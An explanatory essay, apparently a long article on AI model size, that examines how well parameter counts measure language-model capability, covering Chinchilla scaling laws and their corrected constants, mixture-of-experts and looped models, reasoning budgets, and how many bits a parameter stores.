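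Kimi K3 allows a second check, this time of an estimated active parameter count. Before Moonshot released the weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the actual 104 billion. The total parameter count and the number of experts were already public, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two even when much of the design is known.

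A factor of three is about a year's growth at the rate from Kimi K2 to K3, so errors of this size can easily hide the changes of the last few years. Comparing two models by the same method cancels some of the error. Li's line puts the original GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters, a third of the leaked figure. By that method, GPT-4o is more than half the size of GPT-4, while Erdil's estimate makes it about a ninth. Models may therefore have shrunk less in 2023 and 2024 than Erdil thought.

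The later growth is easier to see. On Li's line, GPT-5.5 is about 12 times larger than GPT-4o. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they combine to a factor of about five, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 60, and GPT-5.5 is very probably the larger model. Musk's figures also suggest renewed growth, since he gave 6 trillion parameters for the planned Grok-5, twice the size of Grok-3. Erdil's forecast that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4 was probably right. Grok-3 was larger if the leak about GPT-4 is accurate, and Li estimates 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and 3 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the forecast can't be scored properly until OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish their parameter counts.

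## Why data and compute matter as much as size

If OpenAI published the exact size of GPT-5.5, the figure would be a good guide to the model's ability only in comparisons with models that have the same basic design, similar training methods and plenty of training data. Within those limits, size predicts performance very well.

### The best case for parameter counts

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. The standard measure of its error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

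Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and found that the loss follows a simple curve:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and each tenfold increase lowers it by about 16 per cent. The pattern held over six orders of magnitude. The shape of the model hardly mattered, as a wide transformer with only 6 blocks came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

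This is the best evidence for using parameter counts to measure progress, but all the models had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of web pages. The curve also applies only when size is the only limit on a model's performance, which means training the model on a large enough dataset until it has almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues warned that returns diminish if developers enlarge the model without adding data. By their estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data.

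### Gopher and Chinchilla

Developers mostly enlarged the model and left the data alone. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list five of the largest language models of the time, which ranged from 137 to 530 billion parameters. Four of the five had learned from roughly 300 billion tokens. To find a better way to divide a budget between size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

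L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

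DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the theory, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, but the extra data lowers it by 0.09, so it should outperform the model four times its size. This small difference applies to every token, so over a 100-token paragraph, Chinchilla would assign the correct text a probability nearly 300 times higher than the larger model would.

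The two models took about the same compute to train. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, C ≈ 6ND, Gopher needed 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and Chinchilla needed 5.9 × 10²³. The rule ignores the operations attention uses to compare tokens with each other, but for a model as wide as Gopher, these would equal the rest only for texts of nearly 200,000 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³, almost the same as Chinchilla's. Even if Chinchilla did use 17 per cent more compute, training Gopher on enough extra text to match it would close less than a fifth of the predicted gap.

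The same formula gives only a rough ranking of other models of the period, because their developers used different texts and split them into tokens in different ways.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.05 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
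| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

The smallest model has the lowest predicted loss. Megatron-Turing NLG is almost twice the size of Gopher and gains practically nothing from it.

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. On the 62 tasks that both models attempted from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 per cent to Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only four. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), and four times as much training text could have contained more of the test material.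 But if size mattered most, it seems unlikely that either advantage would make up for Chinchilla being a quarter of Gopher's size.

### What the replication changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula's constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart, where each point's position showed a model's size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. They left out five training runs with oddly high losses, fitted the formula to the other 240, and got noticeably different constants.

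| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The other was that their fitting program stopped before reaching the best answer, because they had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Their published range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, should have raised suspicion, because Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take around 600,000 training runs.

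The main conclusion still holds after the correction. Chinchilla still beats Gopher, although by about half the margin. The correction also supports the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, because Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio in three ways, and only the uncorrected formula gave a different result from the other two.

A simple calculation shows why 20 tokens per parameter is about right. Suppose a developer makes a model 1 per cent larger and trains it on 1 per cent less data. The size penalty shrinks by α per cent, and the data penalty grows by β per cent. At the best split these changes cancel out, and since the corrected α and β are nearly equal, the two penalties should be nearly equal too. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data. Gopher's are 0.050 and 0.132, which means it was far too large for its compute budget.

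Correcting the constants removes some of the more dramatic implications. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only match Chinchilla. With the corrected ones, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, 31 times Chinchilla's size, would match it, so increasing size can still help without more data.

The formula's predictions for much larger compute budgets are also less certain than they look. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the data are consistent with a best ratio of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model size could therefore be from about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

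Later work supports the advice, though researchers are still revising the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice holds under various changes to the original analysis. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that cuts the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds on one large set of training runs, but barely improves the most distant predictions.

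### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But developers also pay every time somebody uses the model, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. A smaller model trained for longer can therefore be cheaper overall.

The corrected formula predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute, but each answer would take half as much. The compute saved on answers would make up for the extra training once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model, which is 2.5 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each.

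Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) generalized this calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at these extreme ratios, so the 35-billion-parameter model would probably need somewhat more text than calculated.

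Developers now train models on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla optimum. In March 2025, Google released Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, trained on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively. The smallest had 2,000 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 520, which is 100 and 26 times the Chinchilla ratio. By the 6ND rule, training the largest took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times as much compute as Gopher, although it has only a tenth of Gopher's parameters.

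Parameter counts have become a less reliable stand-in for compute. When nearly everyone trained on 300 billion tokens, a bigger model almost always took more compute to train. Now the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends largely on how many users a developer expects, and it is more than a thousand times higher for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than for GPT-3. Expected demand is also part of the reason some frontier models shrank after GPT-4.

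### AlphaZero and AlexNet

Parameter counts are even less useful for comparing different kinds of systems. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train.

When the list of 139 systems came out in 2021, readers online tried to break the gap in this case into factors. The first factor is how often a network reuses each weight. On a Go board of 19 × 19 points, each weight in a convolutional layer is used in 361 multiplications and 361 additions, or 722 operations. AlexNet's fully connected layers, which hold most of its parameters, use each weight only once per image. One commenter estimated that AlexNet averages 10 to 15 operations per parameter, which makes AlphaZero's figure about 50 times higher. Adding up AlexNet's layers gives about 24 operations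 per parameter, so the ratio is probably nearer 30.

The second factor is the length of a game. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.3 million images about 90 times each, or nearly 120 million images in all, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. These numbers are fairly close, but a game contains many positions. The commenter assumed a couple of hundred moves per game, which brings the total to about four orders of magnitude. AlphaZero's tree search could account for the rest, since the program evaluates many positions before choosing each move.

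This calculation is very rough. It combines the size of a Go board with the number of chess games, though a chessboard has only 64 squares, because the commenter couldn't quickly find the number of Go games. Another reader wondered whether AlphaZero was too small for the compute used to train it, the opposite of Gopher's problem. But the general explanation seems right. These factors depend on whether the input is a grid, how long a game lasts and whether the program searches ahead, which have little to do with how capable a system is.

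### Better methods

Comparisons across time have a different problem. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a network of a given size. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a demonstration by Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He kept the original size but used modern training methods, and the network made 60 per cent fewer errors.

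Ho and colleagues tried to measure algorithmic progress in language models. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the parameter count N and the amount of training data D with "effective" values, which grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real numbers stay the same. They fitted this version to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Even so, they found that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms had.

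Studies of this kind infer algorithmic progress instead of observing it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Anything the formula leaves out, such as cleaner training text, therefore gets counted as algorithmic progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the estimate, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, made training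 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have given if the separate gains had multiplied. Even with published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

They found most of the missing progress by comparing the two designs at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance level both had to reach. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352-fold of that, and the move to Chinchilla's ratio for another 3.7-fold.

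If this is right, no single number can express how much more efficient new models are than old ones. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap between the designs widens with scale, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

The 3,360 figure is somewhat doubtful because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend becomes very large when extrapolated that far. The finding that gains depend on scale is more convincing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats that finding as conclusively shown, which is probably too strong for experiments this small.

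Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the progress also comes from better data, and warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo-2 with improvements in datasets over about the same period. The early dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later one came from the whole web, with a trained classifier picking text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han write that, on a naive reading of their result, data engineering accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

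### The densing law and distillation

One group has measured progress per parameter directly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective number is the size that a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

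To estimate a model's effective parameter count, researchers trained six small reference models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters. They fitted one curve that predicts the loss on benchmark answers from model size and the amount of training data, and another, using stronger models, that predicts the benchmark score from that loss. Using both curves in reverse, they can take any model's score and calculate how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to match it.

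Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density had doubled about every 3.3 months since early 2023. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, a model nearly three times its size, about four months after Mistral's release. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for the later journal version, which covers 51 models up to April 2025.

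Anything that raises a model's score also raises its density, including longer training. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would perform like one with about 23 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, giving it a density of nearly 3 without any improvement in methods. But the record density rose more than 30-fold, from below 0.1 for the first Llama models to about 3 by late 2024, so longer training explains only part of the increase.

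Some of the rest may not be real. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark questions leak into training data and that some developers tune their models to the tests. The rate also becomes implausible if extended. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years would let a model with fewer than 60 million parameters match one with 70 billion. Li illustrates the law with a much more modest case, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months.

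Developers can also improve a small model through distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The small model learns from the larger model's answers, or from the probabilities behind them, as well as from ordinary text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that what models can do for a given running cost improves about threefold a year, and attributes most of that improvement to distillation.

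Xiao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but the comparison is between small models and their larger teachers. Of the distilled or pruned models in the study (pruning removes the less useful parts of a network), only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the model its developers started from. A distilled model can be less dense than its teacher and still be much better than a model of its own size trained without a teacher. It also benefits from the teacher's training, which neither its parameter count nor its own training compute reflects.

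Li objects that the densing law holds for skills but not for facts. A better method can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but facts still take up space. If a founding year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, and experiments suggest that models store only 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

To test this, Li looked at how well 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 answered questions about obscure facts. If effective size had doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA's science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

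The densing law describes the best model at each date and Li's estimate describes the average one, so they don't quite test the same claim. Newer models also refuse more questions, which Li scores as wrong answers, and that could hide some improvement. But the contrast with GPQA is too large to dismiss. A 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 probably reasons far better than one from 2023 but knows about as many obscure facts.

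## Models whose weights are sparse, reused or compressed

Two models with the same number of parameters can use them very differently. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, while some other models pass each token through the same layers several times. Some models generate pages of reasoning before they answer, and quantised models store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. All of these practices are now common. Longpre and colleagues found that, in downloads from Hugging Face up to 2025, the use of mixture-of-experts models rose sevenfold and the use of quantised models rose fivefold.

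### The dense equivalent of a mixture-of-experts model

People who want a single size for a mixture-of-experts model often take the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts:

dense equivalent ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters).

The result should be the size of a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) that would perform equally well after training on the same text. For Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, the result is about 180 billion.

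*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies the same idea to the experts alone and multiplies their parameter count by √(k/E), where each token uses k of the E available experts. If each expert has e parameters, E × e × √(k/E) equals √((E × e) × (k × e)), the geometric mean of the total and active expert parameters. The intuition is that idle experts add to a model's capacity, but by less than their full size.

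Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a comparison in *Towards Greater Leverage* that tests the rule directly. They trained two models on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks and the dense model averaged 44.0. The geometric mean of Ling-mini-beta's total and active parameters is 3.9 billion, more than a third below the dense model's 6.1 billion, so the rule undervalues it. Some individual benchmarks showed much larger gaps, with Ling-mini-beta 16 points ahead on one programming benchmark and 12 points behind on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

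A different weighting fits this case better. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text. The total count alone gave an R² of 0.926 for the loss, and the active count alone gave 0.641. Their fitted formula is

loss ∝ total^−0.052 × (E/k)^0.018 × E^0.005.

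The ratio E/k is roughly the total parameter count divided by the active count, because experts hold most of the weights, and the last term hardly matters. Substituting this ratio gives a dense equivalent of about total^0.65 × active^0.35, which counts the total about twice as heavily as the active parameters, whereas the geometric mean counts them equally.

| Model | Total | Active | Comparable dense model | Geometric mean | Weighted towards the total |
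|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | About 7 billion | 6.7 billion | 8.8 billion |

The weighted version is exactly right for Ling-mini-beta, which must be partly luck, and 25 per cent too high for DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model that Tian and colleagues mention. The more familiar geometric mean does well on DeepSeekMoE but is wrong by a factor of 1.6 on Ling-mini-beta. Two models are too few to show which rule is better.

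Older models seem to fit the geometric-mean rule much worse. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena estimate in *The qs Inequality* (2026) that DeepSpeed-MoE performed like a dense model with 4 to 5 times its active parameters, GLaM like one with 4 to 6 times, and Switch-C like one with about 3 times. The rule gives about 11, 6 and 45 times, respectively, when applied to the expert weights.

These estimates, however, depend heavily on the formula used to convert differences in loss into differences in size. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena used Kaplan and colleagues' formula. In one comparison, adding experts lowered DeepSpeed-MoE's loss from 2.34 to 2.12, which by that formula is equivalent to making the model 3.7 times larger. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, which accounts for the part of the loss that no model can remove, the same drop is equivalent to making it about 25 times larger. Neither formula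 was fitted to DeepSpeed-MoE's data, so the true multiple could be well above 5.

There probably isn't a fixed formula for combining total and active parameter counts into one number. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models, and in one set of experiments they held the compute per token constant while increasing the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss kept falling, even when the model used only 0.8 per cent of its experts at a time. The advantage over dense models also grew with the training budget, so a model with the same two counts gains more over a dense model when it is trained for longer. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) predicts the loss from five factors, only two of which are parameter counts.

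The advantage can also disappear in very small models. In over 2,000 training runs, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026, *Slicing and Dicing*) found that extra experts kept helping until the expert layers had 128 times as many total as active parameters. But their smallest mixture-of-experts models, with 10 or 20 million active parameters, consistently lost to dense ones. When they gave these models 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively, the results resembled those for larger models, where experts usually helped. Splitting a dense model's feed-forward layers into small pieces without adding parameters made performance worse, so the benefit seems to come from having more parameters rather than from dividing them up.

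All these comparisons assume that both models train on the same text. If they instead use the same training compute, a mixture-of-experts model can beat a dense model with as many total parameters, which the geometric mean can never imply. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this kind of advantage from more than 280 experiments. The dense model needs more compute per token, so it trains on less text. With Ling-mini-beta's training compute, a dense model with 17.5 billion parameters could train on only about 49 billion tokens. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.21 for that model, compared with 2.09 for the 6.1-billion-parameter model that Ling-mini-beta matched.

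### More experts help knowledge more than reasoning

A single dense equivalent also leaves out differences between abilities. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that abilities don't all improve together as experts are added. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 in use. Adding experts steadily improved scores on trivia and common-sense questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it helped up to a point and then lowered scores, even though the training loss was still falling.

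They found that reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Ling-mini-beta had 57 tokens per total parameter, comfortably above that ratio, and it scored slightly higher in mathematics than the dense model it was compared with. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better, so the active parameter count matters for reasoning in a way that can't be seen from the loss alone.

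The total parameter count matters more for knowledge than the active count. In Li's test of obscure facts, the total count gave an R² of 0.67 for mixture-of-experts models, while the active count gave 0.41. *MobileMoE* (2026) describes small models for phones that match dense models that have two to four times as many active parameters. Their advantage is greatest on factual knowledge and reading comprehension.

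*Think Fast* (2026) measures the length of task a model can complete without writing out any reasoning, where length is the time the task takes a human. Among dense models, doubling that length took 2.2 times as many parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, it took 8.1 times as many total parameters or 13 times as many active ones. If the active count measured how much reasoning a model does per token, the factors of 2.2 and 13 should have been similar. The models came from many developers and differed in training data and methods, so the comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment, but it is still hard to reconcile with any simple rule for converting between dense and mixture-of-experts parameter counts.

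### Using the same layers many times

A looped model passes its data through the same block of layers several times. Each pass takes as much arithmetic as a new block would, but adds no parameters.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the extra passes are worth. All their models ran each token through 20 layers. The ordinary ones had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two layers at the start and two at the end that ran once, with a block in between that ran two, four or eight times. After 116 training runs they fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change, replacing the number of parameters by

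N_once + r^φ × N_loop.

N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_loop is the number inside the loop, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, repetition would be useless. The fitted value of φ was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

With four passes, the model has eight different layers, four of them in the loop. Four passes multiply the value of the looped layers by 4^0.46, or about 1.9, so the eight layers perform like 11 or 12 different ones but take as much compute to run as 20. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. Judging the looped model by its parameter count therefore underestimates its performance by about 30 per cent and its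 training compute by about 60 per cent.

φ depends on how the looped model is designed and trained. Adding several parallel streams of data between the loops raised it to 0.65, while a common training shortcut that works out corrections only for the last few passes lowered it to 0.38. The models tested were small, though the disadvantage of looping was about the same in a test with 20 times more compute.

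Developers have also built larger looped models. Schwethelm and colleagues mention Huginn and Ouro, which have about 3 billion parameters and often match much larger dense models, but take correspondingly more compute to train. With equal compute, looped models tend to do worse than ordinary ones on knowledge but as well or better on reasoning. Similarly, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a looped model did almost as well on simple reasoning tasks as an equally deep model with several times the parameters, but was worse at memorising than an ordinary model with the same compute. Adding experts has roughly the opposite effect, helping knowledge most.

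The most extreme example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark whose puzzles each show a few pairs of coloured grids and require the solver to work out the rule that turns the first grid in a pair into the second. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of most language models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters.

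*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report of a competition in which this work won the first paper award, explains the method. The model starts with a draft answer and a list of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, based on the puzzle, the draft and the current notes, then uses them to revise the draft. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds. If each round has six note updates and one draft revision, 16 rounds send the data through the model's two layers 112 times, the equivalent of a network 224 layers deep.

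Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The main change, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), was to replace two networks with one that does both jobs. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses suggest the older model's success also came mostly from repetition, not from its two-level design.

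These models are specialists. The Tiny Recursive Model can't read a sentence, and its developer trained it separately for each kind of puzzle. For ARC-AGI, the training data included many altered copies of the worked examples from the test puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 needs most of its parameters for things that ARC-AGI doesn't test. The result is good evidence that a narrow kind of reasoning can fit into very few parameters, but weak evidence about how small a general model could be.

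### Time spent answering

Language models also reuse their weights when they write out their reasoning, because each new token requires another pass through the network. Under the rule of two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 32 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens does as much arithmetic as one with 320 billion that writes 1,000.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark at two settings. With 6 attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent. OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, which probably raised both scores but doesn't explain the difference between them.

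Reasoning can improve a model's recall of facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with reasoning off and on, and the score for obscure facts rose by 2.3 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because some models refuse more questions after reasoning. On Li's trend line, DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain is equivalent to making the model 12 times larger, and the average gain is equivalent to making a model 1.4 times larger.

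The benefit of reasoning was greatest for moderately obscure facts and vanished for the most obscure ones. Li concludes that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't add new ones. Nakamura and colleagues gave their models more compute at answering time, but those with too many experts still did worse at mathematics.

A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and its reasoning budget. Plots of scores against parameter counts need to hold that budget fixed, or a change in the budget will look like progress per parameter.

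### How much a parameter stores

A parameter stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 different values, and one stored in 4 bits only 16. Models use only a small part of this space to memorise data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They added data until the models could memorise no more. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

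Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li got a lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many of the facts the models could recall. The models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. A model with 7 billion parameters could store about 1.8 gigabytes by this estimate and 3.2 gigabytes by the higher one.

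*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower capacity, 0.78 bits per parameter, for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Capacity therefore depends on the task and the training as well as the model, so "2 to 4 bits" is only a rough range for language models.

If models store only a few bits per parameter, developers should be able to compress the weights without much harm, up to a point. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of knowledge when they rounded the weights to 8 bits. At 4 bits, the capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter, so the models lost about two thirds of the facts when their memory was halved again. These models already held as much knowledge as they could, and the rounding method was simple. A model storing less than its capacity would probably lose less.

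Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), found that rounding the weights after training does more damage to models trained on more text per parameter. Beyond some point, extra training text makes the rounded model worse. This matters for small recent models like Gemma 3, whose developers trained them far past the Chinchilla ratio. A 16-bit copy and a 4-bit copy of such a model have the same parameter count but can perform noticeably differently.

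### One parameter for any dataset

Without a limit on precision, the number of parameters would be meaningless, because a single parameter can store any dataset. In the taxi receipts from the start, rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres cost 4, 5 and 9 euros. A model with the single parameter θ = 0.459 reproduces all three fares if it reads off the first digit after the decimal point for a 1-kilometre ride, the second for 2 kilometres and the third for 3. The same method can store more receipts by adding digits to θ.

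Reading off digits may seem like cheating, since most models are smooth formulas. Steven Piantadosi showed in *One Parameter Is Always Enough* (2018) that a smooth formula can do the same thing:

f(x) = sin²(2^(r × x) × arcsin √θ),

where x is 0 for the first data point, 1 for the second and so on, and r is the number of binary digits kept for each. The arcsine turns θ into an angle. If we measure the angle in half-turns and write it in binary, doubling it moves all the digits one place to the left. The squared sine is the same after any whole number of half-turns, so the digits that move past the point no longer matter. Each step from one data point to the next doubles the angle r times, which brings the next r digits to the front, and these determine the value of f. To fit a dataset, one works out the digits that each point needs, joins them together, and converts the resulting angle back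 into θ.

Laurent Boué extended the demonstration to images and sound in *Real Numbers, Data Science and Chaos* (2019). The formula can fit all of them to any precision, but θ has to be extremely long because it must hold all the information in the data. For example, the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, consist of about 154 million 8-bit numbers. A single parameter that stored them would need 1.2 billion bits, the same number as 38 million ordinary 32-bit parameters.

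The fit is also useless for prediction. In the taxi example, θ = 0.459 gives a fare of 0 euros for a 4-kilometre ride, while θ = 0.4597 fits the receipts equally well and gives 7 euros. Ordinary training could not find θ either, because it improves a fit gradually, and a tiny change to θ unpredictably changes the values produced for later data points.

Piantadosi criticized the habit of judging a statistical model's complexity by counting its parameters. By that standard his formula, which has one parameter, is simpler than a straight line, which has two, although the formula can fit any data. Real networks don't have this problem because their parameters have limited precision. A network can store no more bits than its parameter count multiplied by the number of bits per parameter. Most developers use between 4 and 32 bits per parameter, so the count alone gives that limit to within a factor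 of eight.

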